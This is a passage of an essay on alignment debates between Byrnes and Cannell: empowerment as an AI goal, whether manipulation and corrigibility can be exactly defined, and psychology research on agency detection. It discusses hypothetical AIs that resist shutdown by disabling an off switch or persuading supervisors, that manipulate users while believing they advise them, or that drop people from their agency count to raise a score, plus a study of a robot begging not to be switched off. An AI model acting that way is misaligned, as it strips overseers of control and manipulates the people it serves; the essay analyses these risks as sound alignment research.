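Play-fighting makes a better test, because the two accounts disagree about when it should happen. Many young animals chase and wrestle each other, and Byrnes takes it as obvious that this trains them for real fights. Those fights may be years away, so a young animal can't discover the benefit by trial and error. He concludes that the desire to play-fight is itself an innate drive. If so, animals that have never seen a real fight should still choose to wrestle when they could rest, and Byrnes says they do. He also expects innate play to come with inborn signals, such as laughter in humans and dogs' bow before playing. Rats that have lost their cortex still play, which suggests to him that the drive comes from deeper in the brain.

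Cannell had watched his young dog and cat play. At first, each was about as likely to chase the other. The cat lost nearly every wrestling match, and over time it learned to run for a table or couch. Cannell explains this by a single general signal. A pinned cat has hardly any options, so its brain learns to assign a low value to that position and to the situations that lead to it. On this account, play should change as each animal learns which positions leave it in control, and the cat's did. The brain also wouldn't need a separate inborn drive to avoid each way of getting trapped. Cannell acknowledges that the signal doesn't explain why the animals hold back their claws and teeth, which he attributes to something like empathy.

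Byrnes answered that this explains why a cat being chased tries to escape, but not why the game begins. Two resting animals with nothing to compete for could ignore each other. Cannell had suggested that the dog gains some empowerment by controlling the cat, which would give the dog a reason to start. The cat's reason is harder to find, yet it also ambushed the dog, from places where it could easily get away. A desire for control explains where the cat hid, but hardly explains why it chose to play with a larger animal that usually won. Curiosity might account for the first few games, though it should fade as the results become predictable.

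Byrnes therefore has the better explanation of why animals play, though Cannell has a good explanation of how they improve. The experiments on removing the cortex in rats are weaker evidence about people. Cannell reads them as evidence that small-brained mammals depend on the cortex less than humans, in whom it does almost everything. If he is right, children might have to learn behaviour that is instinctive in rats.

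### Status

The dispute about status is sharper, since Cannell says that the drive for it is "not truly innate at all". He describes an infant that can't yet control its limbs and learns to do so through a general drive for control. Its limb positions and its parents' beliefs are both hidden quantities that affect what happens next. This drive doesn't distinguish between them, so the child learns to influence what its parents think in much the same way as it learned to move its arms. With language, the child learns how other minds work and how people bargain, and an interest in status follows, though none of this needs to be conscious.

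Byrnes finds this worth considering but strongly believes it is wrong. His main evidence is that people differ in how much they care about status. He is fairly sure that these differences are partly genetic, depend little on family environment within a country, and don't particularly track intelligence. If people cared about status only because it helps with most goals, he would expect them all to learn this, and he sees no reason why genes would make some care far more than others.

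Cannell answers that genes can affect what people learn without specifying it. They might set how much weight a child gives to curiosity and how much to control at each age. A very curious child would grow up less concerned with status than a child who cares more about control. This weakens the argument from heritability, because both accounts now predict that genes matter. If Cannell is right, though, the genes that make people care about status should also make them care about other kinds of control, such as money or mastery of tools. Finding genes that affect the wish for status and little else would support Byrnes's account.

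Byrnes also points out that people feel envy and a desire for revenge toward fictional characters, who can't help or harm them. A person who wanted status and respect only as a means to other things should stop caring about them when they bring no benefit. Byrnes admits that this isn't conclusive, because people may learn a simple rule about what is useful and miss its exceptions.

Neither account includes a mechanism. Byrnes complains that calling the status drive an approximation to empowerment takes us about 0% of the way to explaining what the drive is or how the brain implements it. But he doesn't know how the brain implements it either, and knows of no part of the hypothalamus or brainstem where stimulation makes people feel that they have high status.

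### Byrnes's three questions about an AI

In the discussion under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Byrnes separated three claims he thought the proposal needed: that an AI will learn a robust concept of empowerment, that training will make the AI want what the concept describes, and that the result would be good.

Byrnes doubts the first claim, using the example of a pet turtle. An owner with a trillion dollars to spend on it might give it a private lake, a longer life, a bigger brain or a staff of servants. Byrnes can't tell from everyday examples of people helping people which of these would empower it most. Cannell would use the empowerment formula to choose.

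The formula ranks the options, but the ranking can be strange. Suppose the money buys a platform of 1,024 squares, and each square sets off machinery that rearranges the countryside in a different way. A turtle that can walk to any square gains ten bits of empowerment from the platform, even if it doesn't know what the squares do. Cannell would probably avoid this by counting only what an agent with realistic abilities can bring about. The AI would then need a good model of what a turtle can understand, which is close to what Byrnes said he didn't know.

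The second claim worried Byrnes more because nobody had shown him the exact proxy that correlation-guided proxy matching would use. He gave the example of a person who escapes distress at somebody's helplessness by no longer counting them as someone who matters.

A simple scoring rule has the same weakness. Suppose an AI maximises the average empowerment of the agents it recognises, and it recognises three people with 6, 6 and 1 bits. Helping the third person reach 2 bits would raise the average from 4.33 to 4.67, but ceasing to recognise that person as an agent would raise it to 6. If the AI maximised the total instead, dropping the third person would lower its score from 13 bits to 12, but it could raise its score by counting a thermostat as a fourth agent. Both objectives reward errors in agency detection, so the AI's makers would have to keep its judgment of who is an agent independent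 of its score.

Cannell answered that he had made no claim in his essay about what proxy matching would produce, and repeated his general reply that a selfish AI faces the same difficulty.

The dispute about drives affects the proposal directly through the third claim. If people want fun and status only as means to empowerment, then an AI that empowers them gives them what they ultimately want. Byrnes thinks that people want to have fun and not to suffer as ends in themselves, so an AI that pursues only their empowerment would have different goals for them than they have for themselves. Cannell would leave short-term wants to a learned model of human values. But if Byrnes is right about how many separate things people want, that model has to cover many of them, and the "almost" in Cannell's title stands for a large exception.

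In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes decided that the second and third claims shouldn't be judged separately. No training procedure will produce exactly the motivation its designers intended, so he would ask whether people want the motivation it does produce. Apart from empowerment, he found Cannell's practical proposals very similar to his own. Both want to understand human social instincts well enough to write them into an AI, and both would look inside trained systems for the circuits that represent other people. Byrnes expects that understanding the instincts will take a big research project, with results nobody could guess without doing the research. Cannell also expects a big project, but he thinks much of the work will be building such instincts into artificial agents and testing them in simulated worlds.

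## The case that the ordinary concepts have no exact definition

In 2022, Byrnes and Cannell argued mostly about how brains come to want things. Byrnes later turned to the concepts of agency and empowerment. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (11 May 2026), he traces them to a mistaken picture of free will. The word "sunrise" also comes from a mistaken picture, in which the sun moves round the Earth, yet astronomers can define sunrise to the second. Byrnes guesses that nobody will define empowerment that exactly, or at least not in a form that helps with AI.

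Byrnes went looking for an exact definition because of a problem in his plan to model a brain-like AI's motives on human social instincts. One instinct makes people want others to feel pleasure and not to suffer. An AI with only that motive might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, so Byrnes would add the instinct that makes people take pride in following social norms and respecting what others prefer. He worries that an AI with both motives would gradually change the norms until people approved of a future devoted only to pleasure.

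Byrnes isn't sure this would happen, but a definition of manipulation that the AI couldn't stretch would rule it out. He uses John Wentworth's term "True Name" for such a definition, one that would still fit the concept when a powerful system searched for ways around it.

### A will with no causes

Byrnes notes that people often treat their own feelings as properties of things. Someone disgusted by a dirty nappy thinks of the nappy as disgusting in itself. He thinks people do the same with surprise. When an animal keeps surprising us, we treat unpredictability as part of its nature rather than a sign of how little we know about it. Byrnes calls this imagined property "vitalistic force". People see it in animals, other people, cartoon characters and machines that seem alive.

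Real unpredictability is neither necessary nor sufficient for this impression. A Geiger counter's clicks are random as far as physicists know, but they feel mechanical to Byrnes. Homer Simpson still seems alive in a rerun, which is entirely predictable. Byrnes adds that the impression is related to bodily arousal. One commenter complained that this doesn't explain what the impression involves besides unpredictability.

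People attribute wants when they can predict an outcome but not the means. Someone watching a man drink coffee can't predict exactly how his arm will move, but can predict that the coffee will end up in his mouth, and so concludes that he wants coffee. In the intuitive picture, this want explains the movements and has no explanation of its own.

People also apply the picture to themselves. Their thoughts surprise them and yet tend to lead somewhere, so they imagine a self inside that does the wanting. On this account, free will is that self acting on its wants. Because the action has to start with the self, any earlier cause seems to make the self less free. In Byrnes's example, an empty stomach releases ghrelin, a hormone that makes people want food. Someone who knows this may feel a little like a puppet when they get hungry, and the better the hormone predicts what they do, the less free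 they feel.

Byrnes builds the other concepts from this uncaused will. Empowering someone means helping their will get what it wants. Someone is manipulated when an action that seems to be theirs comes from another person's will. If Bob lies about what a button does and someone else presses it, people say that Bob was really behind it. They assign responsibility the same way, so a man who tricks someone into robbing a bank is to blame for the robbery. The same idea applies to corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. An AI could prevent a shutdown by disabling its off switch or by talking its supervisor out of using it. Most people would object to both, and Byrnes thinks they object to the persuasion because it seems to override the supervisor's will.

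He thinks nothing in the world matches this picture, because everything a person wants has causes in their body, their past and their surroundings. He also thinks the picture is partly specific to mainstream Western culture, though he doubts that other cultures' intuitions would help an AI designer.

Byrnes supports the account only with familiar examples, and it may describe some people's intuitions better than others'. One commenter with a Western upbringing saw no conflict between choosing freely and choosing for reasons that an algorithm could follow. But Byrnes's worry about AI doesn't depend on everyone sharing these intuitions, because it would arise for any being whose goals other people can change.

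### Why a better model makes it worse

An AI that helps people has to talk to them, and what it says can change what they want. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) describes this in lasting relationships between people and AI systems, where a user's preferences "evolve through mutual influence". Because the AI is one of the causes of what people want, it can't respect their wants simply by leaving them alone. It needs some way to tell good influence from bad.

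Suppose a woman asks an AI whether to take a job abroad. If the AI has little information about her, it can list the salary, the distance from her parents and the cost of housing without being able to predict her decision. Now suppose it has enough information to predict that she will stay if it mentions her parents first and go if it mentions the salary first. Both versions are true and complete. The AI has to mention something first, and it can predict how either order will affect her decision.

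Byrnes concludes that the better an AI can model someone, the less sense it makes to ask whether it is empowering or manipulating them. He compares the AI to a person balancing a pile of rocks, who doesn't wonder whether the rocks are getting to express themselves. The person can avoid thinking about where the rocks will end up, but that isn't the same as respecting the rocks' choice.

An obvious objection is that people help each other all the time using the same confused concepts, and Byrnes thinks a young AI might get quite far with them. He compares them to his impression, when he walks at night, that the moon is following him. The impression wouldn't stop him from planning lunar missions at NASA, because he would ignore it and use physics. If an AI likewise planned its conversations using an accurate model of people, the idea of manipulation, which belongs to the inaccurate model, would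 no longer restrain it.

Byrnes also points out that people who become good at influencing others mostly use that skill. They call it counsel or inspiration when they approve of it, and manipulation when they don't. An AI that sincerely wished not to manipulate anyone could likewise lead people step by step toward its own goal while believing it was giving them good advice. Byrnes considered making an AI too socially clueless to manipulate people, as some excellent engineers are, but he expects a very capable system to learn how eventually.

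### Comparing with an AI that does nothing

Max Harms, an alignment researcher who works on corrigibility, admitted in 2024 that he couldn't define the difference between counsel and manipulation. As a stopgap, he suggested penalising the AI for both. The AI would compare the values a person would have if it acted with the values they would have if it did nothing, and it would be penalised for any difference.

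For example, suppose a man has a 10% chance of becoming a vegetarian this year if the AI keeps quiet, and a 40% chance if it discusses ethics with him. The rule penalises the AI for the 30-point gap, even if the man asked for the discussion and is glad he had it. Harms describes this defect and gives the history of philosophy as an example of a harmless topic that the rule would discourage.

Byrnes thought the rule was worse than Harms admitted, because plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that he meant only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. He had recently planned to drive home through a small town, learned that an accident had closed the road, and taken a detour. The news changed his plan but not his values, so an AI under his rule could have told him. It should not make him care more about pigs by telling him harrowing stories about them.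 Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the objection and edited his essay to say so.

Harms's answer works for the closed road, but the pig example is harder. A person who already cares about suffering and then learns how much pigs can suffer may only be applying an old value to a new fact. To enforce the rule, someone would have to decide which of a person's concerns are basic and which follow from others, and many people couldn't make that distinction among their own concerns.

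The choice of baseline also causes problems. If a con man will win the person over unless the AI steps in, then the values the person would have if the AI did nothing are the ones the con man wants. An AI that warned the person would be penalised for moving them away from this baseline. Comparing only the next few minutes would help, since the con man couldn't do much in that time, but the rule might then miss slow manipulation by the AI itself.

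### What the person would conclude on reflection

A different baseline is what the person would conclude after unlimited time to think in good conditions. Advice then differs from manipulation in moving people toward that conclusion rather than away from it. This works much better for the cases of the philosophy lesson and the con man, and Byrnes thinks it is worth considering.

Byrnes isn't sure the baseline exists. A person with infinite time to think might go mad, and he isn't confident that everyone's reflection would lead to true beliefs. An AI that trusted its own forecast of where that reflection would lead might also refuse correction from the actual person. His main reason for setting the idea aside, though, is that he doesn't know what reward function or training would give a brain-like AI such an abstract goal. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from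 July 2026, he says he has ideas only for installing goals that are concrete, easy to check on the spot or closely related to people's feelings.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, suggested a version that doesn't need infinite time. It builds on the reflection principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which concerns how much people should trust their own future opinions. If you knew that tomorrow you would put the chance of rain on Sunday at 70%, you should put it at 70% today. In symbols,

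P_today(X | P_tomorrow(X) = q) = q.

The principle has exceptions. You shouldn't defer to the opinions you will hold when drunk, or to your vague memory next month of today's lunch. Demski calls a change of mind legitimate if the person would defer beforehand to the way it comes about. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect to enjoy it and want more, because they don't accept that way of acquiring a desire. On this view, they could refuse to talk to a manipulative AI for the same reason.

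Demski's idea is better than asking people afterwards, because someone an AI has brainwashed will be happy with the result. But it relies on people knowing which ways of changing their minds they trust, and Demski expects the full answer to be as complicated as human values. Byrnes thought "legitimate" was a more helpful word than "not manipulated", but he didn't think it was an exact definition.

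### An AI that doesn't mind what people decide

Byrnes is more sympathetic to the idea that an AI should inform people but have no preference about what they end up wanting. This fits the common intuition that a salesman's facts are suspect because he picked them to make a sale. People might still change their goals after hearing the facts, but the AI wouldn't have been trying to change them.

He rejects the idea because he hopes AI will discover important and surprising things, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people who may not want to hear them. A good teacher notices where a student is confused and tries another explanation, so the teacher cares what the student ends up believing. Since people's beliefs affect their desires, an AI that influences their beliefs also influences what they want.

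One commenter proposed that the AI should care whether people understand the evidence and the arguments, but not whether they accept the conclusion. Doctors do something similar when they ask a patient to explain the risks of an operation in the patient's own words, and then respect a refusal. The proposal seems to answer much of Byrnes's objection, because a teacher can test understanding without requiring agreement. But the AI still chooses which arguments to teach, and it may treat disagreement as a failure to understand. Another commenter noted that a conspiracy theorist also sincerely wants others to understand. Byrnes nevertheless continued in this direction, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he tentatively favours an AI that resembles a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd".

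### Limits on impact, and other people's formulas

Some researchers hope to make AI safe by penalising it for large effects on the world. Changing a person's goals usually has large effects, so such an AI might avoid doing it. Byrnes replies that good advice also has large effects. A doctor who tells a patient about a treatable tumour may affect the patient more than a swindler would. The penalty would discourage both the advice and the swindle, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

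Game theory doesn't help him either, because it usually takes people's goals as given. It can explain why a society punishes those who trick others into crimes, but not which changes to a person's goals are good. He also doesn't think a formal test for agents would be enough, because a person brainwashed by an AI into wanting paperclips could still pursue them cleverly and pass the test.

Byrnes also dismisses attainable utility preservation, a family of methods that penalise an AI for changing how well various goals could still be achieved. He says these methods assume that agents choose freely, when their choices actually have causes. One could make the same complaint about the formula for empowerment, since its maximum covers actions that the person will never take. But the complaint seems too strong, because an engineer can work out from the wiring what flipping a switch would do, even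 if nobody ever flips it and whether or not the flip would have a cause.

### Leaving it to human judgement

The remaining option is to have the AI learn which kinds of influence people consider good or bad, and follow their judgement. Byrnes regards this as giving up on an exact definition. He expects people who work on language models to find it the obvious solution, but offers no opinion on whether it would work for those models. For the kind of AI he studies, he fears that it leads back to the original problem, because people's judgement can shift over the years and the AI may cause the shift.

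Some commenters thought he was asking for too much. One argued that deciding what counts as manipulation will always take judgement, but that people can judge it well enough. Users could tell the AI not to do anything they would consider manipulation and to report borderline cases. In the commenter's example, an AI that is slightly fond of pink ponies reports that it plans to make futures with ponies sound especially attractive, and its owner can then tell it not to.

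Another commenter replied that the AI might steer its owner away from asking, or look for methods that the owner wouldn't call manipulation at the time but would have rejected if someone had described the whole process beforehand. The reply is convincing if the AI really wants the ponies and is much cleverer than its owner. It is less convincing if the AI mostly wants to follow instructions, which is the kind the first commenter had in mind.

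Asking for consent in advance would settle some cases, such as when a person hires a therapist to help them change. But people sometimes agree to therapy and later decide that the therapist manipulated them.

### Control without an uncaused will

A more basic reply is that wanting does not require an uncaused will. One commenter pointed to control theory, the mathematics of systems that steer something toward a target. Such a system measures the difference between the target and the current reading, and acts to reduce it. We can say that "X is controlling for Y" and still ask what caused X to do so.

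The fact that an AI can predict someone doesn't by itself erase the difference between informing and deceiving them. Even a thermostat can be informed or deceived. Set to 20 degrees in a room at 17, it turns on the heating. Its target has a cause, since somebody set the dial. Replacing a faulty sensor gives it better information. Holding a candle under the sensor until it reads 20 deceives it, and the room stays cold. Turning the dial down to 15 changes its goal. An engineer who could predict every click of the thermostat could easily tell these apart, probably more easily than someone who knew nothing about thermostats.

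Another commenter similarly described deception between people using only beliefs and preferences. One person tells another something false, and the other acts on it in a way that serves the liar's preferences at the victim's expense. Byrnes didn't dispute that exact concepts can overlap with the ordinary ones. He saw no point in arguing about whether such a concept is what people "really" mean, and said he had described the free-will picture partly to open readers to the possibility that manipulation has no exact definition. Nobody can mathematically define manipulation or a sock. He is sure that socks are real and could be defined in principle, but he isn't sure of this for manipulation.

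The thermostat also shows a limit of the control-theory reply. Its dial stays where somebody set it, but people's goals change as they learn, and people often want them to. A student who goes to university to find out what she cares about has no fixed set of goals for her teachers to respect. The reply gives a good account of lying to her, but it doesn't explain which changes in her goals would be good.

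Byrnes makes a similar point about Cannell's proposal. He had taken Cannell to mean that an AI would learn what it is to avoid being manipulated and then apply this to people. Byrnes doubts that the lesson would carry over, because an AI that wants paperclips isn't trying to find out what it wants. It will protect its goal, since losing it would mean fewer paperclips, but that experience would teach it nothing about helping people who are trying to find out what they want.

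Cannell answered that Byrnes had misread him, and that the passage in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* concerned technical choices in the mathematical definition of empowerment. He added that empowerment is not the same as freedom from manipulation, and that manipulating people might sometimes be the best way for an AI to maximise their empowerment. He thinks every approach to alignment has to deal with this trade-off, as parents do with their children. The argument about free will doesn't undermine his formula, since it refers only to actions, states and probabilities. But by his own account the formula doesn't include the protection from manipulation that many people would expect from an AI built to empower them.

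### Whether a definition could exist

Wentworth offered a reason to think that a True Name exists. A general intelligence solves hard problems by dividing them into smaller ones. The part working on one of these could do better by taking over the parts working on the others, but a mind in which this kept happening would get little done. Since capable minds exist, they must have some way of preventing it, and that might be a natural form of non-manipulation.

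Byrnes doubts that human minds have such separate parts. Someone with ten minutes to dry a wool sweater before going out doesn't put it in the dryer on the highest heat, because they haven't forgotten that they want to look nice. Wentworth replied that people do lose sight of their larger goals, and conceded that his argument doesn't supply the definition. Even if he is right about minds, the parts of a mind belong to one person, who can judge afterwards whether they worked as they should. An AI and the person it advises may not share a standard for judging the AI's work.

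Byrnes calls his conclusion a "current guess", and his argument doesn't support anything stronger. A concept that grew out of a false picture may still have an exact version. Byrnes acknowledges this when he notes that many intuitive ideas about physics correspond, imperfectly, to rigorous ones. He also mentions temperature, which physicists define exactly even though it would be of no use to an observer who could follow every particle.

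His list of failed definitions is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Limits on impact fail as a definition because they treat good advice and manipulation alike. But he rejected ideal reflection mainly because he can't build it into a brain-like AI, and he rejected indifference because it would make the AI a poor teacher. Neither problem is a reason to think an exact definition is impossible, and someone building a different kind of AI might not have the first one.

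A better reason for doubt is that judging a change in someone's goals requires a standard, and the person's own standards may change too. Suppose a man from a strict religious community asks an AI for books and leaves the community two years later. The AI corrupted him according to the values he had at the start, but freed him according to the values he has now. An exact definition could use either set of values, and the two lead to opposite conclusions.

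One commenter described, with low confidence, a proposal from the Alignment Research Center that tries to avoid choosing between them. The AI would imagine the person's future self after each action open to it, and would act only if those future selves, taken together, approved. This works well against an irresistible advertisement for paperclips. If the AI has ten possible actions and only one involves showing the advertisement, nine of the ten future selves never see it and would hate a world full of paperclips.

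But suppose a single powerful experience would make someone care more about cats, and nothing comparable would make them care more about dogs. The verdict then depends on how much weight the AI gives to the futures that include the experience. If it weights futures with and without the experience equally, the person's concern for cats ends up about halfway between its old level and the level the experience would produce. Other weights give other results, and somebody has to choose them. So manipulation may well have exact definitions, perhaps many, but choosing among them is an ethical decision that can't be settled by better mathematics or a better model of the person alone.

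## What animatronic robots show about how people detect agency

Cannell expects his AI to recognise agents fairly easily. People seem to do this without effort, but animatronic robots suggest that we also easily see agents where there are none. A mechanical pirate on a theme-park ride might turn its head, blink, lift a mug to its mouth and laugh whenever a boat passes. Visitors see a man having a drink, and some wave. But the pirate isn't trying to drink. If somebody took the mug away, its arm would still make the same movement.

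Visitors also know that the pirate is a machine, but they need a lot of knowledge about theme parks, motors and recorded laughter to tell. The simple ability that makes the pirate look alive gives the wrong answer. Cannell's argument needs a single ability that is both simple and accurate.

The counterexample undermines only part of his argument. The pirate doesn't show that an AI would struggle to learn a concept of agency, because a concept can be easy to learn and still apply to the wrong things. It also doesn't show that people's first impressions are usually wrong, since most things that blink and lift mugs are people. How much the mistake matters depends on how many convincing imitations there are and what the observer does next.

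### How little movement it takes

People can perceive agency in something much simpler than an animatronic pirate. In *Perception of animacy from the motion of a single object*, Tremoulet and Feldman (2000) showed adults one small shape that changed speed and direction partway across an empty screen. The larger the changes, the more alive people said it looked. A rectangle also looked more alive if it pointed the way it was going. A programmer could specify the whole display with a few numbers and replay it identically for ever.

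People see a story when several shapes move together. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, made a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 viewers to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others wrote about living beings, mostly people, who fought, hid and escaped. The researchers told a second group to think of the shapes as people. This group largely agreed about the shapes' personalities, and most saw the large triangle as a bully.

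Heider and Simmel also showed a third group the film backwards, and these viewers still mostly saw living beings, though they agreed less about what was going on. Nobody had planned the reversed story. The result therefore weakens the objection that viewers of the original film detected real agents, the two film-makers who moved the shapes around to tell a story, and only put them in the wrong place. The same objection could be made about the pirate, whose designers copied a man drinking.

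The written answers are weaker evidence of what viewers believe, because a viewer can write "the triangle chases the disc" as a convenient summary of a lot of movement without thinking that the triangle wants anything. Infants can't write summaries, so psychologists have studied them to find out which features make a thing seem like an agent.

### Moving by itself, toward something

Infants tend to look longer at events they didn't expect. Luo and Baillargeon used this tendency to study five-month-olds in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* (2005). They showed the infants a box that moved by itself and repeatedly approached a cone, although a cylinder stood nearby. They then swapped the cone and the cylinder. The infants looked longer when the box went to the cylinder than when it went to the cone in its new place, as if they had expected the box to keep the same goal.

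This result disappeared when the box had a long handle whose end was out of sight, so somebody might have been pushing it. It also disappeared when only the cone had been there at first, so the box had never passed over another object to reach it. Both controls count against the simplest alternative explanation, that the infants had only learned to associate the box with the cone. But long looks show only that an infant found something unexpected. The researchers inferred from them that the infants thought the box wanted the cone.

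Infants also seem to expect a goal-seeker to take a sensible route. Gergely, Nádasdy, Csibra and colleagues tested this in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle on a screen repeatedly jump over a barrier to reach a large circle. The researchers then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump than when it went straight across, even though they had not seen it take the straight path before.

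A machine following a fixed script can have both features. A motor inside the box makes it move by itself, and an animator who knows where the barrier is can draw an efficient path round it. If somebody moves the barrier, the path stops being efficient, because the machine still goes round the place where the barrier used to be. The infants in Gergely and colleagues' study noticed this. So even one-year-olds have a fairly good test for a fixed script, but it works only when the surroundings change, and on a ride the mug is always in the same place.

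### Taking turns

A thing that responds to us seems more like an agent than a thing that just moves. In *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) showed twelve-month-olds an unfamiliar furry object that could beep and flash. Only some of the infants saw a version with a face. For some infants, the object beeped and flashed in reply to whatever they did, while for the rest it did so regardless of their behaviour. Then it turned toward something in the room. Infants tended to look where it had turned if it had a face or had responded to them, but not if it had neither feature.

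Watching a robot interact with a person can be enough for eighteen-month-olds to treat it as an agent. In *"Social" robots are psychological agents for infants* (2010), Meltzoff, Brooks, Shon and a colleague had infants watch a metallic humanoid robot play with an adult. For example, the adult asked the robot where parts of its body were, and it pointed to them. When the robot later turned its head, 13 of 16 infants looked where it was looking. In a group that was familiar with the robot but had never seen it play, 3 of 16 did.

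The infants were partly right to detect an agent, because people were controlling both the furry object and the robot. The responses the infants noticed came from those people rather than from the object or robot itself. A fixed script can seem to respond only if a person fits their behaviour to it, the way a ventriloquist times questions to a dummy's answers. But designers can add a little real responsiveness with a single sensor that starts the pirate when a boat arrives, which makes it appear to notice the passengers.

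Responsiveness isn't always enough to make an object seem like an agent, though. Beier and Carey (2014), in *Contingency is not enough*, had infants and adults watch a person interact with an unfamiliar object that responded on cue. Whether the onlookers treated the object as an agent depended on how the person behaved toward it. Infants apparently judge agency partly from other people's reactions. Relying on those reactions makes sense in a family, but it would let one person's mistake spread to everyone who watches.

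### Eyes, and some effects that shrank

Lorenzi and Vallortigara (2021) call faces a powerful cue to the presence of another creature. Human newborns prefer a face-like pattern of three blobs to the same pattern upside down. Infant monkeys that have never seen a face also prefer faces, including those of other species, and adult rhesus monkeys see illusory faces on objects much as humans do. Byrnes suspects that people also have an inborn detector for eye contact. A painted face can easily trigger any of these responses.

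Even the direction an object points can make it seem to have intentions. In *The Wolfpack Effect* (2010), Gao, McCarthy and Scholl asked people to steer a disc around a screen full of small darts. The darts wandered at random, but in some conditions they always turned to point at the disc. People then felt hunted, and this impression changed how they steered. When the darts pointed sideways, people steered differently, although the darts were just as likely to reach the disc.

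Some well-known claims about eyes have held up less well. In *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting* (2006), Bateson, Nettle and Roberts put a picture of either eyes or flowers above the honesty box in a university coffee room. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes. Northover, Pedersen, Cohen and colleagues later combined the experiments on such pictures and generosity in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (2017), and found that the pictures did not make people more generous.

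Something similar happened to a famous 2007 study in which Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants wooden shapes with eyes. One shape struggled up a hill, another helped it up, and a third pushed it back down. Of 16 ten-month-olds, 14 then reached for the helper. Lucca and colleagues repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories with a final sample of 567 infants (*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 2025). About 49% of those who saw the climber chose the helper, as expected by chance.

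People may still detect agency in eyes and in climbing shapes despite these two failures. A person can see a face in a poster without paying more for coffee, and an infant can see that one shape is helping another without preferring the helper. But the failures narrow what the cues can explain. There is much better evidence that simple cues catch attention and create an impression of life than that they reliably change how people treat others. The classic infant studies above also used small groups, so their exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

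### Are false alarms cheap?

A common defence of people's tendency to see agents where there are none is that false alarms do less harm than missed agents. The encyclopedia article *Agent detection* gives the standard example of a twig that snaps in the forest. An animal that mistakes the wind for a predator wastes a little energy, but the opposite mistake may kill it.

Suppose an animal hears 1,000 rustles, 20 of which are predators. Fleeing does it 1 unit of harm and getting caught does 100. A jumpy animal flees from 19 of the predators and 294 harmless noises, so it suffers 313 units of harm from running and 100 from the predator it missed, or 413 in total. A choosy animal flees from only 12 predators and 10 harmless noises, so it suffers 22 units from running and 800 from the eight predators it missed, or 822 in total. The jumpy animal suffers about half as much harm, although 94% of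 its alarms are false. With these numbers, fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%.

This explains how a useful detector could be wrong most of the time, but doesn't show that humans have one tuned this way. If they do, fear should make them find more agents. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) tested this in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*. They frightened people, then had them look or listen for signs of a person in noisy displays. They found little evidence that threat made people report agents that weren't there. Detectors could also be crude for the reason Byrnes gives, which is that crude detectors take up little of the genome.

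More important for the proposal about AI, the defence depends on how much harm the detector's mistakes do, not on its accuracy. According to this defence, the detector is often wrong, but that was acceptable for an animal whose usual response was to run away. Anyone who uses the detector for another purpose has to reassess the harm its mistakes could do. A person who waves at a mechanical pirate loses nothing, but an AI that devotes resources to everything it takes for an agent could lose a lot, and so could the people who depend on it.

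### Knowing that it is only a machine

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), by Horstmann, Bock, Linhuber and colleagues, examined whether adults' first impression of a robot still matters when it conflicts with their later correction of it. Participants worked through tasks with a small humanoid robot, and the experimenter then told them that they could switch it off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot objected, begging them not to and saying that it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen of these participants left it on. The other 30 switched it off, but on average took about twice as long as people whose robot had not objected.

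This fits the idea of a correction that takes some effort. All of the participants knew they were dealing with a robot, and most acted on that knowledge and switched it off after a pause. The 13 who left it on are harder to interpret. Some said they felt sorry for the robot or didn't want to go against its will, but others were surprised or worried about doing something wrong. Even someone who sees no agency in the robot has a reason to leave it on when a laboratory's expensive equipment makes an odd request.

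People hesitated longest when a businesslike robot suddenly begged, although the researchers had expected more hesitation after a friendly chat than after a businesslike session. The researchers suggest that the plea clashed with the impression people had already formed of the robot. If so, some of the delay was puzzlement rather than sympathy.

In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) question whether people who treat robots as agents are making a mistake. People talk to social robots and show them things while knowing that the robots are made of metal and plastic. Clark and Fischer think people treat such a robot as a depiction of an agent, like a puppet or an actor's role. Someone who weeps at Hamlet's death still knows that the actor is alive. Similarly, when a robot stops moving, people can sensibly ask whether the character has fallen asleep or whether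 the machine's battery has run out.

Clark and Fischer's account works well for the pirate. A visitor who waves at it is playing along, so her wave is poor evidence that she has detected an agent. But the account covers only people who know what a depiction is. A five-month-old who expects a box to keep pursuing the same goal is presumably not playing along with the box. Some adults aren't either, such as an engineer Google suspended in 2022 who had argued that one of its programs was sentient. Several commentators on their article objected that people from different cultures may see the same robot quite differently.

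People's reactions to a robot can also differ from their beliefs because they may hold an odd mixture of beliefs about it. Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 90 children and teenagers play with a robot that people were secretly operating. An experimenter then shut it in a closet while it protested. Most participants said that the robot was intelligent, had feelings and deserved fair treatment, but they also thought it was fine to buy and sell it. They don't seem to have mistaken the robot for a person, or to have been playing make-believe.

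Okumura, Kanakogi, Kanda and colleagues found in *The power of human gaze on infant learning* (2013) that twelve-month-olds followed the gaze of both a robot and a human, but only the human's gaze helped them learn about the object it was directed at. So gaze following, which several of the classic studies used as a sign that infants saw an agent, may be only one part of treating something as an agent.

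The human detector now looks better than the counterexample suggested, because quick cues only pick out candidates and slower processes decide how to treat them. Byrnes has sketched a circuit of this kind for small children's fear of strangers, mainly as an exercise. In his sketch, the brainstem triggers fear by default at signs of any adult, but the fear subsides if the learned part of the brain predicts safety and affection, as it does for an adult the child knows well. A visitor's knowledge about theme parks could restrain the reaction to the pirate in the same way. But then the system is accurate only because of learned knowledge, as the original dilemma held, so someone who wants an AI to have human accuracy has to reproduce that knowledge as well as the cues.

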